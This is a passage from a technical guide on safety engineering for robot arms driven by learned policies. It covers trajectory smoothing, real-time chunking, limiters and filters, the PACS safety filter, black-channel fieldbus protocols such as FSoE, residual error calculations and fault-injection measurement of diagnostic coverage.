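A trajectory generator can calculate the correction instead of relying on a curve of fixed length. *Jerk-limited Real-time Trajectory Generation with Arbitrary Target States* (Berscheid and Kröger, 2021) presents Ruckig, an open-source algorithm that does this. Ruckig takes a joint's current position, velocity and acceleration, and calculates the fastest motion to a target position, velocity and acceleration within the velocity, acceleration and jerk limits. It also makes all the joints arrive at the same time. Berscheid and Kröger tested it on more than a billion random trajectories.

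Each target in a chunk needs a velocity as well as a position, because otherwise the arm would have to stop at every setpoint. In the running example, the interpolator can estimate the target velocity from the setpoints immediately before and after the target.

The target must also be far enough ahead for the joint to reach it on time. Correcting the 0.01 rad seam takes 65 ms at Franka's jerk limit of 5000 rad/s³, and 93 ms at a lower limit of 400 rad/s³. If the interpolator aims for a setpoint only 20 ms away, the joint falls behind the plan. Aiming about 100 ms ahead avoids this, but the arm then skips some setpoints and may cut a corner. Ruckig does not account for obstacles, so the arm can hit something on this shorter path even if the motion is smooth.

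### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues try to prevent the seam from forming with a method called real-time chunking. It works with policies that start each chunk as random noise and turn it into a motion over several steps. At each step, the method adds a correction that pulls the new chunk towards the unexecuted part of the old one, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph to match the rest.

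In the running example, inference takes five setpoint intervals, and 25 setpoints of the old chunk remain when it begins. The method treats the 50 setpoints of the new chunk in three groups:

- The first five get a weight of 1, because the arm will execute the old versions while inference runs.
- The next 20 overlap with the old chunk, but the policy can still change them. Their weights fall from 0.88 to almost 0.
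- The last 25 get no weight, because the old chunk has no setpoints for those times.

The weights in the middle group are *W* = *c*(e^*c* − 1)/(e − 1), where *c* falls in equal steps from 20/21 to 1/21. Black and colleagues added this group because matching only the first few setpoints often let the new chunk switch to a different strategy.

They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks and six real tasks with two-armed robots. It worked with inference delays of more than 300 ms, including when the robot was lighting a match. The robot performed the same motion 20% faster than when it waited for each chunk, and more smoothly than with the other methods they tried, including averaging.

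These results make real-time chunking a good way to reduce nuisance stops, but it does not replace a limit check. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, so the method sets no maximum on the remaining step. It also runs on the policy computer and predicts each inference delay from recent ones. If inference takes longer than predicted, the arm runs past the part of the old chunk that the new one was meant to match exactly, and a seam can reappear.

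If the motion controller rejects a chunk and continues with the old one, the policy computer may match its next chunk to setpoints that the arm never executed. The motion controller should therefore report which chunk the arm is following.

Later versions move some of this work into training. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a version that simulates inference delay by training the policy with a fixed series of earlier actions. *DiscreteRTC* extends the idea to policies that represent motion as discrete symbols. The motion controller needs the same checks with either version.

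### Rejecting, clamping and filtering

When a command still breaks a limit, the motion controller can respond in four ways:

| Response | What the controller does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Discards the command or stops the arm | Nuisance stops |
| Clamp | Moves towards the command as fast as the limits allow | Overshoot and oscillation |
| Filter | Averages the command with earlier ones | Delay |
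| Slow down | Follows the planned path over a longer time | Older setpoints |

Rejecting makes the fault visible, although an abort on the Franka arm can also result from lost packets.

Clamping a rate is riskier than clamping a position. Franka's rate limiter uses only the new command and the previous position, velocity and acceleration. Without later setpoints, it cannot plan when to start braking.

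A limiter that always moves towards the latest target as fast as it can will overshoot. If the target jumps by 0.01 rad and then stays still, the joint accelerates at 10 rad/s² and reaches the target after 45 ms, at 0.45 rad/s. It then needs another 0.01 rad to stop. The limiter sends it back in the same way, so the joint keeps swinging about 0.01 rad to either side of the target. A jerk limit increases the overshoot, because reversing the acceleration takes another 4 ms.

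PaddyCube (2021), in *diff_drive_controller oscillates with jerk limits*, reported this behaviour in a wheeled robot, which rolled back and forth for a long time after a command to stop. Without the jerk limit, it stopped correctly. With the user's jerk limit of 0.1 m/s³, the robot takes 4.5 s to slow from 1 m/s to zero, and by then it is decelerating at 0.45 m/s². Removing that deceleration takes another 4.5 s, during which the robot speeds up to 1 m/s in reverse. The cycle then repeats in the other direction. A reply pointed out that these limits only clip the signal and do not plan a ramp.

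The current limiter in ros2_control avoids the oscillation by applying its jerk limit only while the acceleration is growing. ros2_control's *control_toolbox::RateLimiter Class Template Reference* advises users to test that the result is as expected. On a Franka arm, this limiter could still produce commands that exceed the jerk limit while the acceleration falls. The limiter also switches off any limit whose maximum is NaN, which is the default, so a configuration that fails to load could disable the limiter without an error.

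Changing a jerk limit during motion can make an axis reverse unexpectedly. *Unexpected behavior when processing jerk specifications*, a manual page from the drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, warns that this could cause death or severe injury. Reducing an acceleration *a* to zero with jerk *j* changes the speed by *a*²/(2*j*). Suppose joint 1 is braking at 10 rad/s² and still moving at 0.1 rad/s. With a jerk limit of 5000 rad/s³, the joint slows by only another 0.01 rad/s as the deceleration falls to zero. If the program switches the limit to 400 rad/s³ at that moment, the speed changes by 0.125 rad/s, which is more than the joint's remaining speed, so the joint briefly moves backwards. SEW-Eurodrive recommends changing the jerk limit only when the acceleration is close to zero.

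Filtering is gentler, but a filter strong enough to bring a jump within the limits adds a long delay. By default, Franka's client library applies a low-pass filter with a 100 Hz cutoff, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. If a command jumps by 0.01 rad in one cycle, this filter passes about 39% of the jump in the first millisecond, and the resulting speed of 3.9 rad/s is still above the limit. To keep the acceleration below 10 rad/s², a filter of this type would need a time constant of about one second. A gripper moving at 0.3 m/s would then lag its plan by about 30 cm.

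Franka Robotics warns that filtering or rate-limiting a signal that isn't smooth can cause instability or unexpected behaviour. It offers both functions to compensate for lost packets, and recommends switching them off when first testing a new control loop. The overshoot calculated above is one possible cause of instability. A learned policy may introduce another, because it takes the measured joint positions as input. If a limiter holds the arm back, the policy may respond by commanding a larger movement, which the limiter delays again.

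Franka's guide still describes the rate limiter as active by default, but the company turned it off by default in version 0.10.0 in 2022. Franka Robotics' *Class Robot*, the current programming reference, lists it as off and warns that the limiter could distort the motion. An assessor should check the setting in the program.

### How smoothing hides a fault

A limiter or filter can also hide a fault from the checks that follow it. Suppose a bug makes one setpoint for joint 1 wrong by 0.5 rad. During the next 20 ms, a limiter moves the joint only 0.002 rad towards that setpoint, and the joint travels about the same distance again while braking. The tool moves 3 mm. If the agreement check runs after the limiter, it compares two nearly equal numbers and passes, despite the 0.5 rad error in the policy computer's setpoint.

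Some software overwrites the controller's command when it enforces a limit. The *joint_limits_interface Documentation*, which covers an older ROS package, states that the package does this and has no separate buffer for the raw data. A log written after this step therefore contains only commands within the limits.

The log should contain the raw setpoints and the size of each correction, and the controller should stop the arm if corrections become large or frequent. On the Franka arm, the program can compare the command it sent with the one the robot reports back. A difference shows that a filter changed the command or that the controller estimated a missing one.

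### Slowing along the policy's own path

Slowing down keeps the arm on the path the policy planned. If the arm follows a trajectory at a fraction *s* of its planned speed, velocity is multiplied by *s*, acceleration by *s*² and jerk by *s*³. Half speed reduces acceleration to a quarter and jerk to an eighth. In the seam example, the cubic correction with a peak of 150 rad/s² needs *s* = 0.26, which stretches it from 20 ms to 78 ms.

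Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, use this approach to keep a robot safe around people. Their path-consistent safety filter (PACS) works in three steps:

1. It adds the joint movements in a chunk to the arm's current position to get a series of waypoints. The path therefore starts where the arm is, without a jump in position.
2. It uses Ruckig to calculate a fast trajectory through the waypoints within the joint limits.
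3. At up to 1,000 times a second, it tests a short stretch of that trajectory followed by a complete stop on the same path. If no person could reach the arm in that time, or if any contact would stay below an energy limit, the arm continues. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the test.

Römer and colleagues also left joint velocity out of the policy's inputs, so that a slowed arm would not look unfamiliar to the policy.

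PACS was compared with a control barrier function, a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, which can push the arm off its path. The simulation ran 100 attempts at each of three tasks with a moving object on the table.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Usual tool-position controller, no safety filter | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, safety filter off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
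| PACS, limited contact allowed | 72% |
| PACS using one action at a time, limited contact allowed | 44% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

The success rate fell from 91% to 70% when the arm followed PACS trajectories instead of the usual controller. Switching the PACS filter on then made almost no further difference. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to small errors in converting tool movements into joint movements. A designer who adds a trajectory generator should therefore measure its effect separately from the safety filter's.

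They tested PACS on a Franka Research 3 with a jerk limit of 400 rad/s³, less than a tenth of the arm's own limit. The robot sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and moved a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They tried one policy on all three tasks and a second on the handover, with 30 attempts each. Without PACS, the robot completed 79% of the attempts but violated a safety constraint in every one, and it was in an unsafe state 56% of the time. With PACS, it completed 80% and had no violations.

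No violations in 120 attempts is encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% per attempt. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the filter has each person's position to within a known error and no one moves faster than an assumed maximum. Both conditions depend on sensors and assumptions outside the setpoint stream. The guarantee also isn't a performance level, because the hardware and software that run the filter can fail.

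In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of attempts and the control barrier function in 43%. The control barrier function often pushed the arm into positions that the training data did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover. A PACS safety test took 0.20 ms on average, which fits in a 1 ms cycle. Recalculating the trajectory took about 5 ms, so it has to run alongside the control loop. With no person present, the robot finished sorting in 21.7 s instead of 25.2 s because the trajectory generator used more of the arm's permitted speed.

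Slowing also makes setpoints older by the time they run. At half speed, the 25 setpoints that normally run before the next chunk take 1 s instead of 0.5 s. The policy should therefore keep replanning every 0.5 s, and the age limit on camera images should still apply.

### What the limits still allow

Motion that satisfies all three limits can still be fast. If joint 1 accelerates at 10 rad/s², a tool 0.8 m from its axis accelerates at 8 m/s². Starting from rest, the tool passes 0.25 m/s after about 31 ms, having moved less than 4 mm. The jerk limit delays this by only about 1 ms. After 0.26 s, the joint reaches its top speed and the tool moves at 2.1 m/s.

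The designer can set lower limits in the motion controller. At this reach, joint 1 would have to stay below 0.31 rad/s to keep the tool below 0.25 m/s. Limiting one joint is not enough, because several joints can move the tool in the same direction. Franka Robotics lists conditions on tool speed for commands that specify a tool path, but only joint limits for commands that specify joint positions. The motion controller therefore has to calculate the tool's speed from all seven joints. A safety-rated speed limit still requires a separate safety function.

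Franka Robotics monitors the arm's actual behaviour, but states that this monitoring is "by no means conform with any safety norm" and does not guarantee the user's safety. An assessor who quotes this warning should check which functions it covers, because it appears only above the list of "behavioral errors": unexpected contact forces, possible self-collision, torque sensor range, excessive power, and joint or tool speed.

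The warning does not mention the errors for commands that break velocity, acceleration or jerk limits, which are in a separate list. Two of the errors have similar names and are easy to confuse. `joint_velocity_violation` is in the list with the warning, while `joint_motion_generator_velocity_limits_violation`, which concerns the commanded speed, is in the other list. The absence of a warning there does not mean that the command checks are safety-rated.

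## Sending safety signals over a black-channel fieldbus

When a check triggers a stop, the stop signal still has to reach the motor drives. In the running example, a light curtain can connect to one of the arm's safe inputs through its own wires. Machines with many drives and sensors often send such signals over a fieldbus instead, a network that links these devices to controllers. The same cable can then carry both stop signals and setpoints, through switches and interface chips that have no safety rating.

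### The black-channel principle

One way to make a shared network safe is to design every part of it for safety. Verhappen (2012) calls this a white channel in *The Hidden Safety Network* and points out that every repeater, switch and router would then need safety approval.

The usual alternative is a black channel, where designers assume that the network can fail in any way. IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety fieldbuses, defines a black channel as a communication system with at least one element that lacks evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508 (IEC, *Industrial communication networks*, 2024). Safety software in the sender adds information to each message, and safety software in the receiver uses it to detect errors. If the receiver doesn't get a valid message in time, it goes to its safe state.

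The safety calculation excludes Ethernet's own error detection, so a designer can replace a switch without repeating the calculation. A poor network causes nuisance stops but shouldn't make the machine dangerous.

### Eight transmission errors and their countermeasures

IEC 61784-3 names eight communication errors. The draft revision of ISO 13849-2, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists the same eight and allows no fault exclusion for any of them. A fault exclusion is a documented argument that a particular fault need not be considered. Under the draft, a designer could not ignore message loss on the grounds that the cable is only a metre long.

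| Error | Example | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A flipped bit turns "stop" into "run" | Checksum |
| Repetition | A switch sends an old "run" message again | Sequence number |
| Wrong order | An earlier "run" arrives after "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number, time monitoring |
| Delay | "Stop" waits in a switch's queue | Time monitoring |
| Insertion | An unexpected extra message arrives | Sequence number, time monitoring, connection identifier |
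| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Time monitoring, connection identifier, checksum |
| Wrong address | "Run" for one robot reaches another | Connection identifier |

The first seven matches come from a table that Verhappen reproduces. The last follows from the purpose of a connection identifier, a number that belongs to one sender and one receiver. The checksum is normally a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates.

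Delay is hard to detect when it increases slowly, a case IEC includes among its examples. Suppose a sender transmits a message every 2 ms, but a congested switch forwards one only every 2.01 ms. The messages arrive in order and at almost the expected interval, so a timer on the gap between them never triggers. After 10,000 messages, or about 20 s, each message is 100 ms old when it arrives. The receiver therefore needs a way to measure a message's age or limit how many messages can be waiting.

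### One exchange in Safety over EtherCAT

EtherCAT is an Ethernet-based fieldbus common in motion control. Its safety protocol is Safety over EtherCAT, also called Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE). EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) describes an exchange between an "FSoE master", normally the safety controller, and an "FSoE slave", such as a drive.

Imagine a version of the running example in which each joint drive supports FSoE. One exchange with the drive of joint 1 works as follows:

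1. The safety controller builds a frame containing a command, the safety data, a checksum and the connection identifier. Here the data mean "joint 1 may move".
2. It sends the frame and starts its watchdog.
3. The ordinary EtherCAT controller copies the frame, unchanged, into the data for the drive.
4. The safety part of the drive, typically two processors, checks the frame. If it is valid, the drive accepts the data.
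5. The drive replies with a frame of its own, which might report the joint's measured position.
6. The safety controller checks the reply. Only after a valid reply does it build the next frame and restart the watchdog.

Step 6 prevents the slow build-up of delay described above, because each connection never has more than one unanswered frame. The watchdog also times the whole round trip instead of the gap between arrivals.

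The smallest frame has six bytes: one for the command, one for data, two for the checksum and two for the connection identifier. Both ends keep track of the sequence number and include it in the checksum calculation rather than sending it in its own field, so a repeated old frame fails the check even though its data are undamaged.

According to an ICube Robotics tutorial on FSoE, the ordinary controller in step 3 needs no safety certificate because it only copies data. In a robot cell, this could be the motion controller. If a bug there damages a safety frame, the drive should detect the damage.

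### What happens when the watchdog expires

If the cable breaks just after the drive has accepted a frame, and both watchdogs are set to 100 ms, the drive keeps its permission to move for another 100 ms. Its watchdog then expires, it enters the Reset state, and its safety outputs go to their safe state. The safety controller receives no reply, so its watchdog expires at about the same time, and its safety program can then stop the other joints.

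A gripper moving at 0.3 m/s travels 3 cm in those 100 ms, and a tool at 2.1 m/s travels 21 cm. The motion controller may have started braking earlier because its setpoints also stopped, but engineers cannot assume this in a safety calculation. When they calculate the distance between a light curtain and the robot, they must allow for the full watchdog time, even if messages normally take 2 ms. A stop signal that goes from a scanner to the safety controller and then to a drive crosses two connections, each with its own watchdog.

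Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, written by a representative of the EtherCAT Technology Group, gives 100 ms as a typical watchdog setting and explains that a few damaged frames have no effect until the watchdog expires. The group's slides, however, list a failed checksum as an immediate cause of a reset. The two accounts are consistent because there are two checksums. EtherCAT's own checksum filters out most damaged frames before they reach the safety software, which treats them as missing. If damage gets past that check and the FSoE checksum catches it, the connection resets immediately.

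After a reset, the two devices must go through four more states before the drive can move:

- **Session:** they exchange session numbers, according to a manual from the controls maker Beckhoff.
- **Connection:** the safety controller sends the connection identifier.
- **Parameter:** the drive receives its safety settings, including the watchdog time.
- **Data:** normal exchange resumes, and the outputs may leave the safe state.

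Even then, the safety program should keep the stop latched until someone resets it.

EtherCAT also has ordinary watchdogs, which are easy to confuse with the FSoE watchdog because both default to 100 ms. Beckhoff's *General notes for setting the watchdog* describes the ordinary ones as a "safety device" that switches outputs to a preset state when data stop arriving. That description is not a safety rating, so an assessor should check which watchdog a design relies on.

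### A lost stop command

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses a scenario in which radio interference at 2.4 GHz blocks an emergency stop command to a mobile warehouse robot. The scenario comes from a hazard analysis at Amazon Robotics, not from a reported accident. The watchdog does not trigger, and the robot does not detect that it has missed a command. The sender does not detect the loss either, because the protocol has no acknowledgements.

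A watchdog can miss the loss of a stop command if other messages restart its timer. For example, if a heartbeat arrives every 50 ms and the stop command is a separate message sent once, 10 ms of interference can block the command without delaying any heartbeat.

Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 ms, and that the sender repeat an unacknowledged command up to three times. The target is to deliver every command within 50 ms, during which a robot at 2 m/s travels 10 cm. Four attempts 10 ms apart would fit in that time. But if interference lasts 100 ms, all four attempts fail, and the sender detects the failure but can't fix it by radio. The proposal was still in development in March 2026, and field trials had not been scheduled.

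A safer design allows movement only while the safety controller keeps renewing its permission. FSoE works this way. To stop joint 1, the safety controller changes "may move" to "may not move" in its next frame. If that frame is lost, EtherCAT sends it again in the next network cycle. If no copy gets through, the drive's watchdog expires and the drive goes to its safe state. In the Siemens humanoid cell described earlier, the robot likewise stands still if the wireless connection fails.

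An acknowledgement confirms only that the receiver got the message. The drive can reply correctly while a worn brake lets the joint keep moving, so the safety controller should also check measured speed or position after a stop command.

### PROFIsafe and CIP Safety

PROFIsafe, which runs on PROFIBUS and PROFINET, and CIP Safety, which runs on EtherNet/IP and other networks, use the same black-channel principle but monitor time differently. PROFIsafe resembles FSoE. A safety controller and a device exchange frames in turn, and each has a watchdog. The controller and device both include a running number in the checksum calculation, so an old frame fails the check. In CIP Safety, the sender puts a time stamp on each message, and the receiver calculates the age of the data. This suits one sender with several receivers because the sender doesn't have to wait for a reply to every message. However,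 the devices must regularly compare their clocks. CIP Safety also sends longer data twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and the receiver compares the copies. For a robot cell, the choice usually depends on which network the drives and safety controller support.

### The residual error calculation

No checksum catches every error, so a designer has to show that undetected errors are rare enough. A safety function at SIL 3 may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Communication should account for no more than 1% of this, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is one undetected error in about 114,000 years.

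The sources differ on how binding the 1% figure is. Hauke and colleagues report that both IEC 61784-3 and the German test principles GS-ET-26 set it as a limit. The EtherCAT Technology Group writes that IEC 61784-3 "highly recommends" it, and Verhappen gives 1–2% as typical. A designer who uses more than 1% should expect to justify it.

The basic formula multiplies the error probability by the number of chances for an error:

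Λ = *R* × *v* × *m*

Λ is the rate of undetected errors per hour, *R* is the probability of an undetected error in one message, *v* is the number of messages per hour, and *m* is the number of connections that the safety function uses. One message every 2 ms is 1.8 million messages per hour. For a single connection, the highest permitted probability is

*R* = 10⁻⁹ / 1,800,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

If a stop crosses two connections that share the 1%, each message may have only half the probability of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Since its fourth edition, IEC 61784-3 has also required the total to include errors of timeliness and authenticity, such as messages that are old or from the wrong sender. Therefore, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ is an upper limit that applies only if corruption uses the whole allowance.

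A 32-bit checksum fails to detect a randomly scrambled message about once in 2³² times, a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is low enough only if no more than one message in about 420,000 is damaged, or one every 14 minutes with a message sent every 2 ms. The designer must therefore either assume that the damage rate stays below this limit or enforce it.

In the first approach, each bit is usually assumed to have a 1% chance of being wrong. At that rate, 38% of six-byte frames would contain an error, far more than on any network a robot could work on. EtherCAT Technology Group claims fewer than 10⁻⁹ undetected errors per hour for FSoE under this assumption, and TÜV SÜD Rail has approved the protocol. An assessor can't reproduce that claim from the checksum's length alone. FSoE uses a 16-bit checksum for every two bytes of data, and one in 65,536 randomly scrambled messages would pass a 16-bit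 check. The result must also depend on other features, presumably including the checksum's exact formula, the short blocks it protects and the reset after a failed check.

In the OPC Foundation's safety protocol for OPC UA, a standard for exchanging machine data, the receiver switches to safe values if a second communication error follows too soon after the first. An operator must acknowledge the fault before the receiver resumes. According to the foundation, at most 4 in 10 billion communication errors go undetected, so limiting errors to one an hour keeps the undetected rate to at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the 1% allowance for SIL 3.

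Calculations like these can be too optimistic. Partly for that reason, IEC removed an approximation formula from the fourth edition and now expects an explicit calculation for the checksum in use. The basic model also treats bit errors as independent, although one electrical disturbance can damage several neighbouring bits. A 2024 amendment adds a model for such errors.

Designers who use certified devices with an approved protocol don't have to repeat this work. A team that writes its own protocol, as a robot start-up might for a wireless stop button, has to address all eight errors and calculate the residual error rate itself.

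### Why a wrong setpoint arrives intact

A black-channel protocol protects a message from when the sender's safety software adds the checksum until the receiver's safety software checks it. Suppose the policy in the running example commands joint 1 to move the gripper towards a person's hand at 0.3 m/s. If that setpoint travelled over FSoE and passed the drive's checks, it would almost certainly be unchanged.

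Hardware faults that occur before the checksum is calculated also go undetected. If a memory fault in the policy computer changes a setpoint from 0.2 to 0.7 rad, the software calculates the checksum from 0.7, and the message passes every later check. A policy with a frozen camera can also send correctly numbered messages.

Installing the protocol on the policy computer would not by itself make that computer a safety device. IEC states that implementing a safety profile in a standard device is not enough, and EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Specification* likewise requires each device's implementation to meet the safety target. A product label such as "FSoE, SIL 3" therefore describes what the protocol can support, not the quality of the data a particular computer sends over it.

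The protocol also does not protect against attackers. Anyone who knows the protocol and its current numbers can calculate a valid checksum for a false message, so Control Engineering goes too far in claiming that the receiver would detect intentional as well as accidental changes to safety data. IEC 61784-3 excludes security and calls for additional measures against unauthorised access.

### Which signals belong on the safety channel

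Designers normally use the safety channel for signals that come from safety-rated devices and on which a safety function depends:

| Signal | Usual direction | If messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or enable | Safety controller to drive | Drive stops |
| Speed limit on or off | Safety controller to drive | Drive stops |
| Measured position or speed | Drive to safety controller | Safety controller stops the arm |
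| Policy setpoint | Policy computer to motion controller, on the ordinary channel | Motion controller brakes, without a safety rating |

Stop, enable and speed-limit signals have an obvious safe value, and FSoE drives can use them to control their safety functions, such as safe torque off. The measured position also belongs on the black channel if it comes from a safety-rated sensor, because the safety controller uses it to check what the arm is actually doing.

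No setpoint value is safe in every situation, since even a zero can move the arm on some interfaces. FSoE's strict error handling is also a problem, because one failed checksum resets the connection, whereas the ordinary channel on the Franka arm can fill in a few missing commands. Message size is a smaller problem than either, though an FSoE frame holding seven 32-bit setpoints (28 bytes) would need 59 bytes, including 28 bytes of checksums.

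The two channels can still share a cable. Control Design's *How to expand the fieldbus and enable functional safety of a robot* (2025) describes robots from the controller maker NexCobot that have separate controllers for motion and safety. The joint drives support FSoE, and an NVIDIA Jetson computer handles AI. The article also suggests that safety decisions could use AI vision. The vision system would then need its own safety assessment, because sending its output over FSoE would not give it a safety rating.

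### What would give a setpoint safety status

A setpoint deserves safety status only if a safety function depends on its value and the whole chain that produces it meets the required performance level. For a learned policy, this would require several changes:

- The designer would have to specify what makes a setpoint safe in each situation, in terms that someone can test.
- The cameras, joint sensors and policy computer would need suitable hardware, with enough fault detection for that level.
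- The policy's software would need an accepted method of assessment. Hauke and colleagues note that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 does not cover specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Negri lists a technical specification on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as expected in 2026.
- Only then would a safety protocol be useful for sending the setpoint.

Copying an ordinary setpoint into the safety controller's program does not make it a safety signal. Hauke and colleagues recommend reviewing the code for places where a signal with a lower performance level (PL) could override one with a higher level. For PL d and e, they also recommend tracing data through the program, preferably with a software tool. In a robot cell, that trace should show that no value from the policy computer can cancel a stop.

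A more practical option is for the safety controller to calculate a simple setpoint itself. For example, it could use safety-rated position measurements to move the arm back along a short, tested path at 0.1 rad/s. Engineers can specify and test that motion completely, so sending its setpoints over FSoE makes sense.

The safety controller could also check a policy setpoint before passing it on. If it confirms that the commanded speed is below 0.3 rad/s, the drive can rely on that limit. The policy still sets the direction of motion, so the gripper may be moving toward a person's hand.

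## Measuring diagnostic coverage against computer faults

The timers, value checks and rate limits described so far each catch some computer faults, but a designer can't tell how many from the design alone. The designer has to cause faults on purpose and count how often the arm reaches a safe state in time. This gives a figure for diagnostic coverage (DC), the share of the dangerous hardware failure rate that the checks detect.

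The policy computer gets no safety credit for a high DC, but its DC shows how often the safety controller would have to stop the arm without help from the other checks. The same procedure applies to safety-rated parts, whose DC does count in the safety calculation.

### From failure modes to a DC figure

The measurement has five steps:

1. List the dangerous failure modes, meaning those that would leave the arm in hazardous motion if no check acted.
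2. Estimate the rate of each one from component makers' data or repair records.
3. Inject each fault many times, at random moments and in different arm positions.
4. Record when the fault took effect, when a check reacted and when the arm reached its safe state.
5. Multiply each failure rate by the share of trials in which the arm reached the safe state in time. Add up the results and divide by the total failure rate.

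Injecting faults at random moments matters because the reaction time depends on when the fault occurs, and a reaction that comes too late counts as a miss. If the GPU in the running example hangs just after delivering a chunk, the chunk timer triggers 0.65 s later, but if it hangs just before the next chunk is due, the timer triggers after only 0.15 s. A tester who always injects the fault just before a chunk is due would never see the worst case.

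The rates and results in this table are invented:

| Failure mode | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Trials stopped in time | Detected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crashes or loses power | 400 | 60 of 60 | 400 |
| GPU hangs | 300 | 60 of 60 | 300 |
| Chunk is malformed | 100 | 57 of 60 | 95 |
| Camera interface freezes | 100 | 54 of 60 | 90 |
| Chunk is valid but wrong | 100 | 12 of 60 | 20 |
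| Total | 1,000 | 243 of 300 | 905 |

The DC is 905/1,000, or 90.5%, which is just inside the medium band. Counting all trials equally would give 81%, because the rare failure modes would weigh as much as the common ones. The result depends on rates that may be little more than guesses. If valid but wrong chunks were twice as common, the DC would fall to 84%, which is in the low band. That rate is the hardest of the five to estimate, because silent faults leave no error record.

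A rating from a standard's table cannot replace fault-injection trials. The watchdog ratings in IEC 61508, for example, are the maximum for each technique, and a poor implementation, such as a heartbeat sent from a separate thread, can achieve far less coverage. Hauke and colleagues treat verifying the diagnostic coverage (DC) values as a separate step in checking a performance level, and fault injection is the most direct way to do this.

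### Confirming that each fault took effect

Some faults are easy to produce. A tester can end the policy process, start a GPU calculation that never finishes or switch off the computer. A small program between the camera driver and the policy can repeat an old image, and another between the policy and the interpolator can change setpoints.

*Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) describes a program of this second kind on a real robot hand. The program intercepts each joint target and delivers a changed one. A faulted trial lasts 30 s, with 10 s before the fault, 10 s during it and 10 s of recovery. The controllers under comparison already turned the object at different speeds in the first interval, so their fault tolerance could not be ranked directly. For a setpoint check, the last interval shows whether the controller ends its hold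 correctly.

Joint faults and computer faults need separate tests. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) studies worn or damaged joints, where the setpoint may be right but the arm doesn't follow it. Such tests provide little information about a failing computer.

A command to inject a fault can also have no effect. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the simulator's records after each run and discards the test if they don't confirm the fault. It tested two learned policies on six simulated tasks with eight types of fault, such as delayed arm commands, changed gripper commands and altered friction. These faults are in the policy's inputs, outputs and surroundings, not in the GPU that runs it.

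In one experiment, all 1,600 injected faults took effect, but only 1,230 exposed the policy to the intended hazard. The other 370 runs ended in ordinary task failures. For instance, a change to the timing of a handover cannot cause a dropped object if the robot never reaches the handover. In a diagnostic coverage measurement, such a run counts as neither a detection nor a miss, so the tester has to repeat it.

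The robots violated a safety rule in 699 of the 1,600 runs. Five of the eight fault types, from a missing word in the instruction to altered friction, each had 67 or 68 violations in 200 runs. Such similar counts from different faults suggest that the policies or the tasks also contributed to the violations. Tian and colleagues also ran 1,600 controls in which the injection changed nothing, and these produced no false reports of a fault-related violation. A diagnostic coverage test needs the same kind of controls, because the injection program itself may slow the computer enough to trigger a timer.

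Task success is a poor measure of safety in these tests. In a later experiment, 82 runs completed the task despite a safety violation.

### Flipping bits in a GPU

Calculation errors inside a GPU are harder to imitate. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to do it. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is accurate but extremely slow. Using a program to change numbers in the layers of a neural network is fast but ignores how the GPU works. They chose a compromise, a tool that flips bits in the registers of a real GPU while it runs.

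The choice of tool affects the measured coverage. Chai and colleagues traced more than 90% of the crashes they examined to causes such as invalid memory addresses and registers. A tool that changes only the network's numbers cannot produce most of these crashes, so a designer who relied on it would underestimate the watchdog's coverage.

Researchers injected temporary faults into six small language models on an NVIDIA A100. An average of 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different answer with one flipped bit, and 85.6% did with eight.

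Measured coverage depends heavily on which faults the tester samples, because the position of the flipped bit changed the type of failure. In the low-order bits tested, a flip crashed about 17% of runs and silently changed the answer in less than 1%. A check that caught only the crashes would therefore detect about 94% of these failures. But a flip in the highest exponent bit silently changed up to 24% of answers, while crashes stayed between 18% and 30%, so the same check would catch only about half the failures.

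Computer faults may affect robot policies differently from language models. A language model picks whole words or word parts, so a small calculation error often leaves its output unchanged. If a policy outputs joint angles, almost any error would change them slightly, though usually by too little to matter.

### What silent corruption looks like

Permanent faults produce a different mix. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA and Duke University used more than three million simulator hours to model a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. In each run, they held one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran one of 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each test one type of calculation, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices.

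They compared memory contents with those of a fault-free run. About 25,000 cases were silent corruption. In another 28,000, the GPU reported an error or the program hung, meaning it ran for more than twice its normal time. Neither number includes faults that changed nothing.

The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values. Of these, 1.01% were NaN or infinity, 50.68% were zero and 48.31% were other valid numbers. NaN and infinity are rare because they normally require several exponent bits to flip together. Zeros are common because a fault in the control circuits can stop a calculation from running, so the output memory keeps the zeros it started with.

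A rough calculation shows what simple checks might catch if each silent case were like a single corrupted value:

| Faults assumed caught | Cases caught | Share of 53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hangs and reported errors | 28,000 | 53% |
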